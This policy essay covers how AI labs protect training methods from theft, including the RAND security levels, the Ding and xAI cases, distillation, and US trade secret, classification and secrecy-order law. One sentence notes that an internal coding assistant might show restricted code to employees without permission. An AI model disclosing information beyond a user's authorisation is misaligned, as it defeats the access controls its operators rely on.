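The resulting catalogue lists 44 kinds of attack, 38 of them from an earlier RAND study on protecting model weights. Most of the six new ones work because people can see, hear or remember an insight. A spy can draw it out of a researcher in conversation, hire a former employee, read a screen over somebody's shoulder or watch an office from outside.

A training system that takes tens of thousands of lines of code is harder to take than a short idea. But Brass-Gershovich and colleagues found no strong link between how valuable an insight is and how easy it is to protect. Some insights are also visible to outsiders, as the idea of a reasoning model was.

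The panel worried most about people. The researchers note that staff who let something slip in casual conversation are a major risk that technical controls cannot remove. The panel also thought that even an amateur with $1,000 could exploit exposed passwords, badly configured systems, gullible employees and the knowledge of former staff. These attacks succeed through the defender's mistakes rather than the attacker's skill. A newer worry is the AI assistant that a company gives its programmers. If the assistant can read all the company's code, it may show a restricted method to an employee who has no permission to see it.

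### Five levels of protection

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues set out five security levels, each meant to stop one class of attacker. Each level includes the precautions of the levels below it.

| Level | Attacker | Examples of what the company does |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | One amateur, several days, up to $1,000 | Adds a second check to passwords, encrypts disks, installs software that detects intruders |
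| 2 | One professional, several weeks, up to $10,000 | Shares sensitive research only with teams that need it, trains staff, follows a set procedure when people leave |
| 3 | Ten professionals, several months, up to $1 million; or an insider | Divides research into formal compartments, screens recruits, bans personal devices for research, monitors unusual behaviour |
| 4 | A hundred specialists, one year, up to $10 million | Cuts research networks off from outside, requires two people to open the most sensitive material, shields buildings, restricts foreign travel |
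| 5 | A thousand specialists, several years, up to $1 billion | Admits only people with a government clearance or its equivalent, bans remote work, may house staff on site |

Fourth-level attackers include many foreign intelligence services running ordinary operations, and fifth-level attackers are the most capable states pursuing their highest priorities.

Companies could probably start on the lower three levels now, and the third resembles what defence contractors already do. The researchers did not inspect any company, but they guess that many AI developers have the first two in place.

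Companies might need government help to reach the top two levels. A private employer can check an applicant's references and criminal record, but it cannot search intelligence files for signs that the applicant works for a foreign service. Hardened buildings need specialised construction and official accreditation, which can take years. The fifth level bars anyone from belonging to more than one of the most sensitive compartments, which is awkward in AI research because people often need to combine ideas from different areas.

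Some panel members with an ordinary cybersecurity background doubted that shielded rooms and soundproofing were worth the money. Most of those with an intelligence background considered them essential protection against foreign states. Both groups largely agreed that strict security was expensive, but they disagreed about whether the secrets justified the expense.

Company review of what staff publish appears only at the fourth level, as one of 39 added precautions. Government review would strengthen that precaution, but the company would still be responsible for the other 38.

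The study's main weakness is that it measures opinion. The panel could judge an attack feasible without knowing how often anyone tries it. Only one of the twenty specialists was an expert in AI research, so the panel was better placed to describe how spies work than to say how soon a stolen method becomes worthless because everyone has found it.

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues also decline to say which insights deserve protection, and they do not estimate the damage from losing one. A company could use their framework to work out what it would take to stop a foreign intelligence service, but not whether doing so is worth the effort. The workshop took place more than a year before RAND published the study in July 2026, so its judgments about AI assistants in particular may be out of date.

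### Google's missing files

The best documented loss is Google's. Linwei Ding, a software engineer there, began uploading confidential files to a personal account on Google's own cloud service in May 2022 and continued for almost a year. According to the indictment, he uploaded more than 1,000 files. NDTV Profit's *Who Is Linwei Ding?* reports that he downloaded the material to his own computer in December 2023, less than two weeks before he left. By then he had discussed a senior post at one Chinese start-up and founded another, Zhisuan. Mint's *500 secret AI files and a China startup* quotes a Zhisuan document about Google's computing platform: "we just need to replicate and upgrade it."

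In January 2026 a San Francisco jury convicted Ding on seven counts of stealing trade secrets and seven of economic espionage. The judge, Vince Chhabria, threw out the espionage counts on 20 August, as Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026) reported. He found too little evidence that Ding knew or intended, while copying the files, that the Chinese government would benefit. Ding applied to a Chinese government-backed talent programme only later in 2023, after the uploads had ended. On 1 September Chhabria sentenced him to one day less than a year in prison.

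The Justice Department is appealing against the loss of the espionage counts, according to Associated Press' *Beijing blasts US sanctions on 5 Chinese firms tied to ex-Google engineer* (2026). MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding's company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft* reports that Ding is appealing against his conviction. In October the State Department imposed sanctions on Zhisuan and four other Chinese companies. It said one of them, the start-up programme MiraclePlus, had given Zhisuan seed money. MiraclePlus denies this, according to The Straits Times' *US sanctions Chinese venture firm in Google AI secrets case*.

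The files described Google's AI chips, the equipment that connects them, and the software that makes thousands of them work as one supercomputer. They were mostly about the machines used for training rather than the training methods, so the case is only indirect evidence of how well companies protect algorithmic insights. It also doesn't show whether anyone in China built anything useful with the files.

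The Ding case is better evidence about security. Ding, an employee of Google, one of the world's richest technology companies, copied material for months and still had the files when he was about to resign. The RAND framework puts insiders like him at the third level, where it recommends software that blocks the copying of sensitive data and monitoring that detects unusual behaviour. Google either lacked such controls or had controls that did not stop him.

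A publication rule would have made no difference, because Ding published nothing. The law already forbade what he did, so the more relevant question is whether the penalty deters others. Chhabria thought the standard range of zero to six months did not reflect how serious the theft was.

### What a job candidate can give away

A lawsuit that xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, filed against OpenAI in September 2025 concerned training methods more directly. Eight xAI employees had left for OpenAI, and xAI claimed that they had taken source code and other confidential information. Judge Rita Lin dismissed the suit in February 2026, finding no allegations "about the conduct of OpenAI itself," as quoted in Qazinform's *Federal judge dismisses xAI lawsuit against OpenAI over alleged trade secret theft*. She dismissed xAI's revised complaint on 15 June, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI wins dismissal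 of trade secret lawsuit by Elon Musk's xAI* (2026).

By then the case rested on a single talk. According to Mondaq's *File First, Pay Later*, xAI alleged that an engineer named Xuechen Li had described its reinforcement learning and other post-training techniques for the Grok 4 model during a recruiting presentation at OpenAI. Lin found two faults in the claim. xAI had not shown that OpenAI's staff knew they were hearing its secrets, because the "confidential" marking on a slide might have referred to the recruitment itself. And even if they did hear secrets, a company does not unlawfully acquire them by passively receiving what a candidate volunteers.

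Lin did not decide whether Li revealed anything. Blumberg's *OpenAI's feud with Musk's xAI carries on* reports that xAI gave notice of an appeal in July, hours before OpenAI asked the court for more than $1 million in legal costs. If Lin's ruling stands, employers will face little legal risk when job candidates volunteer secrets, although the candidates can still be liable. That would leave a substantial gap in the protection of ideas that can be explained in a conversation.

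Staff moves, which Toner raised in her Senate testimony without giving figures, may transfer far more than thefts do. Staff who leave take some knowledge of what does not work, which the RAND researchers counted as part of an insight when they analysed their workshop. An engineer who remembers that three promising ideas failed in large training runs can save a new employer the cost of repeating them without copying any files.

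A company can sue more easily when there are records of someone taking its secrets. In July 2026 Apple sued OpenAI and two former Apple employees over hardware secrets. It alleged that one of the employees had kept a company laptop, used a login fault to reach Apple's network after he left, and downloaded dozens of confidential files. These claims are unproven and don't concern AI training, but xAI did not have evidence like download records about Li's talk.

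A publication rule would not normally cover a talk to a few recruiters, but engineers' contracts already forbid them to reveal secrets in one. A strict publication ban might encourage poaching, because a company that could no longer read about a rival's method would have more reason to hire somebody who knew it. When engineers move between American companies, the methods they know stay in the country, but each company that learns a method gives foreign intelligence services another place to steal it from.

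### Copying a model's answers

American developers complained in 2026 that rivals, notably Chinese ones, had trained on the outputs of American models. In this technique, called distillation, a developer sends a strong model a very large number of questions, records the answers, and trains its own model to answer the same way. If the strong model shows its step-by-step reasoning, the new model can learn from that too.

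Distillation gives the copier some of the original model's abilities without revealing how its developer produced them, so it is closer to imitating a product than to stealing an algorithmic insight. It can still take away much of the developer's advantage, since customers care about what a model can do rather than how it was developed.

It is hard to tell how much distillation has helped any particular rival. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues note that the Chinese company DeepSeek matched leading American models on several tests with about a tenth of the computation and budget. They credit this partly to innovations including distillation from reasoning models, but do not say whose models. They also warn against taking the low cost at face value. DeepSeek's widely quoted figure of $5.6 million covered only the final training run, and analysts put its total hardware spending at well over $500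 million.

An American company can see that a group of accounts has sent an unusual number of questions, but not what the people behind them did with the answers. Similar wording in a rival's model is also weak evidence of copying, because the internet is full of chatbot text and a developer that trains on web pages may pick up another model's phrasing by accident.

A publication rule would not stop distillation, because distillation uses the answers that the company sells. A developer can limit suspicious accounts, hide its models' detailed reasoning or restrict who may use its best model. A government that wanted to prevent copying would have to regulate access to models, which would affect paying customers as well as spies.

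### The four-month gap

If rivals obtain the leaders' methods quickly, by any route, their models should not be far behind. Epoch AI scores models on a scale that combines many tests, and the best open-weight models have trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January 2026. The gap in scores was 8 points, about the difference between OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. Epoch AI had earlier estimated the average lag at three months.

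How far open models lag depends on what the tests measure. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reported in October that the best open model was six to seven months behind in cyber skills. On a test of reasoning about photographs of furniture assembly, the lag was about seven months. *How far behind are open models* compares results on public and private tests and argues that the gap is almost twice as large as the public ones show. It adds that some companies that host open models may run them badly, which would make the gap look larger than it is. The true lag may be nearer eight months than four.

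Even if we knew exactly how far open models lag behind the leading ones, we would not know how their developers keep up. If every important method leaked four months after its discovery, and followers trained their models as fast as the leaders do, open models would be four months behind. They would also be four months behind if nothing leaked and followers made the same discoveries on their own four months later. Better security would widen the gap in the first case but not in the second. If followers had instead copied the answers of the leaders' models, protecting the methods would do little to slow them.

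Differences in computing power make the estimate even harder to interpret. Open developers might already have all the leaders' methods and lag only because they have fewer chips, or they might have found better methods of their own that make up for a shortage of chips. The estimate also depends on release dates, so a company that holds back a finished model for six months will appear less far ahead than it is. Some American companies release their weights too, so an open model is not always a foreign one. For these reasons, the rise from three months to four is not evidence that American companies have become better at keeping secrets.

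Commercial secrecy, whether strict or lax, has not left the best open developers years behind. The short gap is consistent with two explanations. Aschenbrenner, who expected a lead of years if American laboratories kept their methods secret, could say the gap proves that the laboratories failed to do so. Someone who thinks restriction is pointless could say that rivals find the methods anyway.

### How to measure the leaks

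A company could estimate how often its secrets leak by planting false details in its documents. This is commonly called a canary trap, and the RAND framework includes it at its fourth level. The company gives each group a slightly different version of a document, each containing a harmless but unusual setting. If one of those settings turns up in a rival's code or paper, the company knows that the document leaked and which group had it. A company that planted fifty details in a year and saw three surface would have a crude leak rate of 6 per cent. That would be a minimum, since a careful thief would test a method and discard the details that didn't help.

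Companies could also hire testers to try to steal a decoy method, with budgets that match the RAND levels. If seven of ten teams with $10,000 each succeeded, the company would know it had not reached the second level. Nobody could afford to imitate a billion-dollar operation, so the test would provide little evidence of how well a company could resist the most determined states.

Staff moves are harder to study, but the auditor imagined earlier, who would collect the companies' old methods and their dates of first use, could do it. For each method, the auditor would also need to know when people who understood it left, where they went, and when their new employer first used it. If methods usually reached the new employer within weeks of such a move, while comparable methods that no departing employee knew took a year, the moves would be the likely cause. If both kinds took about as long to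 arrive, independent discovery or published papers would be a better explanation. Foreign laboratories would not open their records to an American auditor, but many open-weight developers describe their methods when they release a model, so each method must have been in use by the release date.

American intelligence agencies may already know about some thefts of training methods by foreign states. They could publish the number without naming the companies or the sources. An agency that wants more power over AI has a reason to publicise only the alarming cases, so the figure would be much more informative if the agency also published how many suspected thefts it had investigated and ruled out.

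## How trade secret law differs from classification

Trade secret law protects a company's information only if the company has chosen to keep it secret. If an engineer copies a company's secret training method, the company can sue him and federal prosecutors can charge him. If the company had described the method on its blog the week before, he would have done nothing wrong. With classified information, a government official decides what must be kept secret, and the person who discovered the information may have no say. Separate rules for nuclear data and patent applications let the government keep inventors who have never worked for it from disclosing their work.

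### What an owner can protect

The Economic Espionage Act of 1996 made stealing trade secrets a federal crime, and the Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016 let owners sue in federal court. Both are now in one chapter of the federal criminal code. Nearly every state has a similar law.

The U.S. Code's definition of a trade secret covers all kinds of business, scientific and technical information, including methods, processes and code, even if nobody has written it down. The owner must take reasonable measures to keep the information secret, it must have value because it is secret, and other people must not be able to find it out readily by proper means. Hattingh, a legal scholar, points out in *New AI Transparency Rules Have a Trade Secrets Problem* (2025) that trade secrets can include research ideas, knowledge of what does not work, and even the fact that a company is pursuing a particular capability,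 as well as algorithms and weights.

"Reasonable" is a modest standard. In 1970 a federal appeals court held that DuPont did not have to put a roof over an unfinished chemical plant to keep its legal protection, after two photographers flew over the plant and took pictures that could have revealed a secret process. An AI company that limits access to its code and makes its staff sign confidentiality agreements would probably satisfy a court too. Yet such a company might be only at the second of the five security levels in the RAND study, which would leave its legally protected methods open to theft by a foreign intelligence service.

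### Lawful and unlawful ways to learn a secret

Trade secret law prohibits *misappropriation*, which PolicyRisk, a website that summarises federal statutes, describes as getting, using or revealing someone else's secret without permission, especially by wrongful means such as theft, bribery, lying, spying or breaking a duty of confidence. Independent discovery and reverse engineering are lawful, so a rival that finds the same method through its own experiments may use, sell or publish it.

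A rival that independently develops a company's secret method may apply for a patent on it. The company could then be accused of infringing a patent on a method it was already using. Federal law gives the company a defence if it had used the method commercially for at least a year before the application.

Reverse engineering means working out how a product was made by studying it, and the standard example is taking apart a machine bought in a shop. It is less clear whether distilling a rival's model counts as lawful reverse engineering when the rival's terms of service forbid it.

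Trade secret law does not stop the owner from disclosing the secret. Meta did not need permission under that law to publish the training method that DeepSeek later drew on. Disclosure is also irreversible, because anyone may use a method once it is in the open literature. If a thief published it, the owner can pursue the thief but usually not the readers.

### Lawsuits, prison terms and whistleblowers

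An owner who wins can get an order that stops the defendant from using or revealing the secret. According to PolicyRisk's *§1836 Civil Proceedings*, the court can also award damages for the owner's losses and the defendant's unfair gains, or a reasonable royalty instead. If the defendant acted wilfully and maliciously, the court can add up to twice that amount. The owner has three years to sue from when it discovered the theft or should have.

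In extraordinary circumstances, a judge can order federal officers to seize property before the accused knows about the case. The trade secret's owner must convince the judge that the accused would otherwise hide or destroy the material, and must put up money in case the seizure turns out to be wrongful. The court normally holds a hearing within seven days. Seizure could work well for a laptop full of training code, but it would do nothing about an idea an engineer remembers.

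Federal law has two trade secret crimes, theft and economic espionage. A person commits theft by knowingly taking a secret for the economic benefit of someone other than the owner, while intending or knowing that this will injure the owner. The maximum sentence is ten years. Economic espionage requires intending or knowing that the offence will benefit a foreign government or its agents, and carries up to fifteen years and a $5 million fine. The espionage charges against Linwei Ding, the former Google engineer, failed on the requirement about foreign benefit, but his convictions for theft stood.

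Organisations face larger fines. The maximum for economic espionage is $10 million or three times the secret's value to the organisation, whichever is greater. That value includes the research costs the organisation avoided by stealing the secret. If a company had spent $200 million on experiments to find a method, a firm that stole it to benefit a foreign government could owe $600 million. The fine would be difficult to collect if the firm had no assets in the United States.

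An employee may disclose a trade secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer solely to report or investigate a suspected violation of law, and may include it in a court filing under seal. The employee is not liable for either disclosure under federal or state trade secret law. An employer that leaves this immunity out of its confidentiality agreement with an employee cannot recover extra damages or legal fees from that employee.

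The immunity applies only to reports of suspected legal violations, and it doesn't cover telling a newspaper. It doesn't protect an engineer who believes a new training method is dangerous but legal, even if the engineer speaks only to a federal agency in confidence.

A company keeps its trade secret protection when it shares a method with a government agency in confidence. Under a separate criminal statute, federal officials who, without authorisation, reveal trade secrets they learned at work face up to a year in prison and the loss of their jobs.

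### Who may classify, and what

Classification rests mainly on an order by the president, and a later president can replace it without Congress. The current rules come from Executive Order 13526, which President Obama signed in December 2009. An official may classify new information only if four conditions hold:

1. The official has *original classification authority*, which belongs to the president, the vice president, agency heads whom the president names, and officials to whom they delegate it.
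2. The US government owns or controls the information, or it was the government or someone working for the government who produced it.
3. The information falls into one of eight categories, which include weapons systems, cryptology, and scientific or economic matters relating to national security.
4. The official judges that disclosure could reasonably be expected to damage national security, and can identify or describe the damage.

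Officials label information according to the harm they expect from its disclosure, using Confidential for damage, Secret for serious damage, and Top Secret for exceptionally grave damage. They may not classify information to hide lawbreaking, avoid embarrassment or restrain competition. They also may not classify basic scientific research that is "not clearly related to the national security." That rule would protect a paper on why neural networks learn. It offers less protection to a paper on training a frontier model for half the price, since an official could argue that the paper is clearly related to national security.

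The second condition matters most for AI companies. An official cannot classify a private company's method, however dangerous, if the government has no claim to it. The government usually acquires a claim through a contract. If the Pentagon paid a company to develop a training method, that method would be eligible for classification, but the company's commercial methods would not. The boundary could become hard to find if the same engineers worked on both and reused code.

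To see classified information, a person needs a favourable security decision, a signed confidentiality agreement with no expiry date, and a need to know that information. Prosecutors mainly rely on the Espionage Act of 1917, which is older than the modern classification system and applies to "information relating to the national defense." Wilfully passing such information to someone with no right to it carries up to ten years in prison. Delivering it to a foreign government can carry life in prison or, in a few circumstances, the death penalty. A separate provision, also with a ten-year maximum, covers classified information about codes and ciphers.

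In classified information cases, prosecutors do not have to show that anyone made money or that an owner suffered a loss, as they do in trade secret cases. A whistleblower at a company may also give a trade secret to a state official or any lawyer, whereas one with a security clearance has to use approved channels, such as an agency's inspector general.

Classification has a nominal end date. If an official cannot name a date or event after which the information will be harmless, the usual term is ten years, which can be extended to 25. Most permanently valuable records are automatically declassified at 25 years, but agencies can exempt sensitive ones for much longer.

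### Two rules that reach private inventors

Under the Atomic Energy Act, Restricted Data is secret from its creation, even if no official has decided to classify it and the government has no claim to the information. The term covers all data on the design, manufacture or use of atomic weapons, on the production of plutonium and enriched uranium, and on the use of those materials to produce energy, except what the government has declassified. The Act sets no date for automatic release.

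Under the Atomic Energy Act, someone who communicates Restricted Data intending to injure the United States or help a foreign nation can go to prison for life. The maximum is ten years if the person only had reason to believe the disclosure would have that effect. The Act also bars patents on inventions useful only in atomic weapons, although an inventor may be able to apply to the government for a discretionary award.

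Mark and Scher see the Act as a ready precedent for controlling AI research. Under the scheme they discuss, agencies could classify sensitive AI research done outside government, and publishing it would have consequences similar to publishing other classified information. They think Congress would have to pass a new law first.

Nuclear weapons are easier to define than dangerous AI methods. A physicist who calculates how to compress plutonium knows roughly what she is working on. The paper that introduced the transformer was about machine translation, and a rule that made it secret as soon as it was written would have had to cover a great deal of ordinary computer science. Having an official decide each case would avoid that problem, but the official would have to learn of the work before its author published it.

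Officials get that notice under the Invention Secrecy Act because inventors submit their applications to the patent office, which shows potentially sensitive ones to defence agencies. If the head of an interested agency decides that publication would harm national security, the Commissioner for Patents must issue a secrecy order and withhold the patent for as long as the national interest requires (Federal Register, 2025).

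Secrecy orders come in three types. The first mainly prevents unlawful exports and still lets the inventor share the work with Americans for legitimate purposes. The second covers classified material and lets the owner show it to people with security clearance. The third, the general order, applies where the others do not and normally forbids disclosure to anyone without the patent office's consent. George Davida, a computer scientist in Milwaukee, received a general order in 1978. An order lasts one year, according to the Federal Register, but the office can renew it each year without limit.

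An inventor who breaks a secrecy order can lose rights to the invention and also faces the prison term and fine that Davida risked. Congress has not changed the fine since 1951. The inventor can ask the agency for compensation for the damage the order caused, or for the government's use of the invention. If they can't agree, the agency may pay up to 75 per cent of what it considers fair, and the inventor can sue for the rest. Lost sales are hard to prove, though, for a product the inventor was forbidden to describe.

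There were 6,471 invention secrecy orders in effect at the end of fiscal year 2024, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Invention Secrecy Activity*, which reproduces patent office figures. The office issued 356 new orders that year, up from 125 the year before. The Navy sponsored 168 of these and the Air Force 113. The NSA sponsored two, after sponsoring none in the previous four years.

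As in 1979, most orders cover work that the government paid for, so these totals overstate the burden on private inventors. In 2018, 43 of the 85 new orders went to inventors who were neither government employees nor contractors (Federation of American Scientists, 2018). *Your patent sucks*, an unofficial transcript of a video about the system, lists only 18 such orders for fiscal 2025 and 6,543 orders in effect in total, but these numbers do not come from an official table. Even 43 is a tiny fraction of the hundreds of thousands of patent applications the office receives each year. The agencies' criteria remain secret, so outsiders cannot tell whether any recent orders concern AI.

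### The four regimes compared

| | Trade secret | Classified information | Restricted Data | Secrecy order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Who decides** | The owner | An authorised official | Congress, through the Act's definition; officials can declassify | The patent office, at an agency's request |
| **Whom it binds** | People who owe the owner confidence, and anyone who knowingly takes or uses the secret | Mainly people with clearances; the Espionage Act can reach others | Everyone | The applicant and others who know of the order |
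| **What an independent discoverer may do** | Use, sell, publish or seek a patent | Use and publish, if the government has no claim to the work | Disclose nothing without permission | Use and publish, unless they know of the order |
| **How long it lasts** | As long as the information stays secret | Usually 10 to 25 years, sometimes much longer | Until the government declassifies it | One year, renewable |
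| **Who sues or prosecutes** | The owner; the Justice Department | The Justice Department | The Justice Department | The Justice Department |
| **Whether the owner can waive it** | Yes | No | No | No, but the owner can ask for a permit or appeal |

The table shows the rules as written. Export controls could add a licensing requirement in any column, and the First Amendment might stop the government from enforcing some of these rules against private researchers.

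### One method, three discoverers

Suppose three teams independently find the same way to train a language model with a third less computation. One works at an AI company without government contracts, another works under a professor with a National Science Foundation grant, and the third consists of contractors at Los Alamos, an Energy Department nuclear weapons laboratory.

A company has a trade secret as soon as it takes reasonable steps to protect a method. It can use the method to train its next model, license it to a partner or publish it. An official who thought publication dangerous could ask the company not to publish, as the NSA asked Xerox in 1989, but could not classify the method. If the company applied for a patent, the government could impose a secrecy order, which gives the company another reason not to apply.

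A professor with a government grant will probably write a paper about her result. Her university can usually own any patentable invention from the grant, while the government gets a free licence to use it. A government lawyer might argue that she produced the result for the government, since it paid for the work, but her university would reply that the grant supported her own research. National Security Decision Directive 189, the 1985 policy on fundamental research, is based on the assumption that officials can classify some grant-funded results, but nobody has settled how far that power extends to a method that also works outside government.

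Under Executive Order 13526, a grantee who believes that her results require classification must protect them and send them to the appropriate agency, which has 30 days to decide. Leonard Adleman's 1980 grant had a similar condition, with twice the waiting time. Both depend on the researcher recognising the danger, and few professors who had found a cheaper way to train chatbots would consider whether it needed to be classified.

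The contractors cannot decide on their own to publish. They produced the method for the government, so an official can classify it immediately if the other conditions are met, and the laboratory reviews staff papers before release whether or not the work is classified. The method is probably not Restricted Data, because it concerns language models in general. If the team had tuned it on weapons test data, the resulting model might well contain Restricted Data, and parts of its description might also qualify.

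If a professor independently discovers a company's secret method and publishes it first, the company loses its trade secret and has no claim against her. But if an official has classified government contractors' version of the method, the contractors still may not discuss it, even though foreign laboratories can read her paper and start using the method the same week. Under the executive order on classification, information does not automatically lose its classification when it appears elsewhere.

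A government that wanted to keep this method from foreign laboratories would therefore have full control over the contractors, doubtful control over the professor, and influence over the company only through persuasion or purchase. Classifying the contractors' version would not protect the method for long unless the professor and the company also kept it secret. An AI version of the Atomic Energy Act would fill this gap by basing secrecy on the subject matter instead of the person's relationship with the government.

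### When an employee leaves

An engineer who resigns from a California AI company can start at a competitor the next day. An 1872 state law voids any contract that restrains someone from working in a lawful profession, trade or business, with narrow exceptions such as the sale of a company. California courts apply it strictly, and since 2024 a statute has extended it to agreements that employees signed in other states.

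An engineer who changes jobs must still keep his old employer's secrets, and the employer can sue if he uses them, but it usually cannot stop him from taking the new job. In 1995 a federal appeals court upheld an order that kept a former PepsiCo manager out of a new job at a competitor for several months, because he would inevitably have relied on what he knew of PepsiCo's plans. California courts reject this reasoning, and the Defend Trade Secrets Act limits it. As quoted by IPWatchdog, the Act bars injunctions that prevent someone from taking a job, and any conditions on the job must rest on evidence of threatened misappropriation rather than on what the person knows.

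Recruiters also have considerable freedom. When Judge Rita Lin dismissed xAI's suit against OpenAI, she found that asking a new hire about past work is not the same as encouraging theft, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Again Defeats X.AI Trade Secrets Suit Over Code, Ex-Staff*.

In trade secret law, it is hard to separate an employer's secrets from an employee's skills. An engineer who changes jobs may use his general experience, including a good sense of which experiments are worth running, but not a specific recipe that his old employer keeps secret. Much of what a senior researcher knows falls between the two, and his old employer usually can't find out which parts he has used.

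A cleared engineer who leaves a weapons laboratory can change jobs freely, but he cannot use classified information in his new work unless the new employer has cleared staff and a need to know it. He must keep the information secret whether or not a competitor would profit from it. If he knew Restricted Data, he also may not disclose new weapons ideas that he works out at home in retirement. An engineer whose old company received a secrecy order on an invention has a narrower duty. He may not describe that invention, for example in a job interview, while the order lasts.

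Classification would add most to company secrecy by restricting what departing staff can disclose from memory, which trade secret law in California does little to prevent. A former employee with a lifelong duty to the government would risk prison for a conversation over which he now risks, at worst, a lawsuit that his old employer may lose. Classification would also interfere with the movement of staff that helped California's technology industry grow, and companies would have to get clearances for researchers, who are often foreign nationals.

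### Who may look inside a company

A trade secret does not give a company an absolute right to keep information from the public. *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984) concerned pesticide data that Monsanto had given the Environmental Protection Agency, some of it when the law promised confidentiality and some when it did not. The Supreme Court held that trade secrets can be property under the Fifth Amendment, so publishing the data covered by that promise could be a taking that required compensation. Publishing the rest was not a taking, because Monsanto had no reasonable expectation that the agency would keep it secret.

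Under the decision, if a federal agency reviewing AI companies promises to keep their training methods confidential so that they will share them, a later Congress that wants to publish those methods may have to pay the companies. An agency that makes no such promise is free to publish, but companies will share less with it.

California has passed two disclosure laws that treat trade secrets in opposite ways. One of them, Senate Bill 53, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2025, requires the largest frontier developers to publish their frameworks for managing catastrophic risks. Developers may redact whatever is necessary to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. They must describe and justify the redactions as far as those concerns allow, and keep the unredacted text for five years.

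Hattingh criticised this approach while the bill was still a draft. He gave the example of a company that invents an efficient safety test which rivals could copy as soon as they knew its basic premise. The company could black out the whole test and still comply, leaving the public unable to judge the test. He also expected companies to claim trade secrecy in doubtful cases, because nobody would check. He proposed requiring companies to disclose information the public needs to understand catastrophic risks, and allowing the state attorney general to contest redactions.

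Drawing on *Monsanto*, he also worried that if a law always lets companies withhold trade secrets, they may come to expect this. They might then have a stronger claim for compensation if a later legislature required more disclosure.

Federal classification has more formal checks than company secrecy. Under Executive Order 13526, a cleared employee who thinks a document should not be secret can challenge its classification, members of the public can request a review, and an interagency panel hears appeals. These procedures are slow and agencies often refuse requests, but someone other than the person who classified the document has to consider whether it should stay secret. SB 53 has no comparable procedure for reviewing a company's redactions.

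The other law, Assembly Bill 2013, has no trade secret exception. Since January 2026 it has required developers of generative AI to post a high-level summary of their training data covering twelve topics, including the sources or owners of the datasets, the number of data points, any cleaning or processing, and the use of synthetic data. Popular AI's *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?* (2026) notes that the Act sets no penalties of its own, so the state would probably enforce it through its unfair competition law.

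xAI sued on 29 December 2025, three days before the law took effect, and posted a short summary of its own the next day. It argued that a fuller summary would destroy its trade secrets without compensation, that the law unconstitutionally forced it to speak, and that terms such as "dataset" were too vague. Hattingh doubted the first claim in *xAI’s Trade Secrets Challenge and the Future of AI Transparency* (2026). A company with a clever way of filtering data, he wrote, could state that it filters its data without revealing how. He knew of no case in which a company had persuaded a court that a disclosure rule seized a trade secret outright, though the more usual argument, that a regulation goes too far, has sometimes succeeded.

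Judge Jesus Bernal refused to suspend the law on 4 March 2026. According to PPC Land (2026), he accepted that datasets could in theory be trade secrets, but found that xAI had offered mostly abstractions. xAI conceded in its complaint that many AI companies use overlapping data, and did not claim that its own datasets were unique or its cleaning methods distinctive. A company seeking this protection has to identify the secret precisely enough for a court to separate it from general knowledge in the field. It can usually do so in a sealed filing, without making the secret public.

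xAI's speech claim came closer to succeeding. Bernal thought the summaries were probably commercial speech, which gets less constitutional protection because it gives customers information about a product. He saw a "distinct possibility" that xAI would eventually win on this claim, but that was not enough to suspend the law.

xAI, which has since become SpaceXAI, appealed. It says that even a partial list of its sources could show rivals which data to collect, while the state replies that it has yet to name a specific secret it would have to publish. OpenAI's own summary suggests that the risk is small. It names broad groups, such as public material, data from partners and users, and synthetic data, and adds that collection began around 2018. A rival could learn very little about training from that, though a stricter reading of the law might demand more.

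The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, heard the case on 18 November 2026. Atkins (2026) reported in *9th Circ. Doubts XAI's Challenge To Calif.'s AI Disclosure Law* that the judges seemed sceptical of xAI's position. As of 28 November they had not published a decision. Bernal has paused the case in his own court during the appeal, and developers still have to post their summaries.

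Nine days before the hearing, the same appeals court had upheld California's requirement that companies report emissions from their own operations and the energy they buy, but blocked a rule about emissions by their suppliers and customers, according to National Law Review's *Ninth Circuit Upholds California’s Scope 1 and Scope 2 Emissions Reporting Requirements* (2026). Most of AB 2013 concerns what a developer did with its own data, so it is closer to the rules the court upheld. The topic most like the blocked rule is probably who owns the datasets.

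If xAI wins broadly on free speech grounds, the ruling could endanger laws that already exempt trade secrets. LawAI, a legal research institute, warns that the company's argument would call into question SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, another law on frontier AI risks. A win on trade secret grounds alone would affect these laws much less, because both already let companies withhold trade secrets.

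## Whether courts would allow a ban on publication

A law that made researchers submit papers to an agency and wait for permission would be a prior restraint even if the agency approved almost all of them. An author who published without asking would break the law whatever the paper contained. The First Amendment also limits punishment after publication, but courts are more hostile to licensing requirements, because a censor can stop a work before the public has read it.

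The voluntary reviews of the 1980s avoided this problem because authors could refuse. A request can still become a restraint if officials back it with threats. In 1963 the Supreme Court ruled against a Rhode Island commission that only sent book distributors notices listing objectionable titles. The notices mentioned prosecution, and a police officer usually visited afterwards to ask what the distributor had done.

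Courts allow some licensing of speech. In *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), a Baltimore cinema manager had been convicted of showing a film without submitting it to the state's censors. The Supreme Court overturned his conviction and said that censors must decide quickly, go to court themselves if they want to ban a film, and prove their case there. Mark and Scher add that the licensing standards must be clear. A review of AI papers on this model might give an agency thirty days to read a manuscript, then require it to sue the author or let the paper appear.

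Even with a fair procedure, the agency would have to convince the judge that the paper was dangerous. The standard of proof comes mainly from two cases about newspapers.

### Troopships and the Pentagon Papers

Jay Near published a Minneapolis weekly that accused local officials of protecting gangsters and regularly attacked Jews. A Minnesota judge shut it down under a state law against scandalous newspapers. In *Near v. Minnesota* (1931) the Supreme Court reversed the decision, five to four. Chief Justice Charles Evans Hughes wrote that the chief purpose of press freedom was to prevent restraints before publication. He allowed a few exceptions, such as stopping the publication of troopship sailing dates in wartime.

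In June 1971 the New York Times began printing a classified history of American decisions in Vietnam, known as the Pentagon Papers. The government obtained a court order that stopped the series for fifteen days, until the Supreme Court lifted it by six votes to three. In a short unsigned opinion, the Court said only that the government had not met its heavy burden, and all nine justices wrote separately. Lawyers now usually quote Justice Potter Stewart, who, joined by Justice Byron White, would have required proof that disclosure would "surely result in direct, immediate, and irreparable damage to our Nation or its people."

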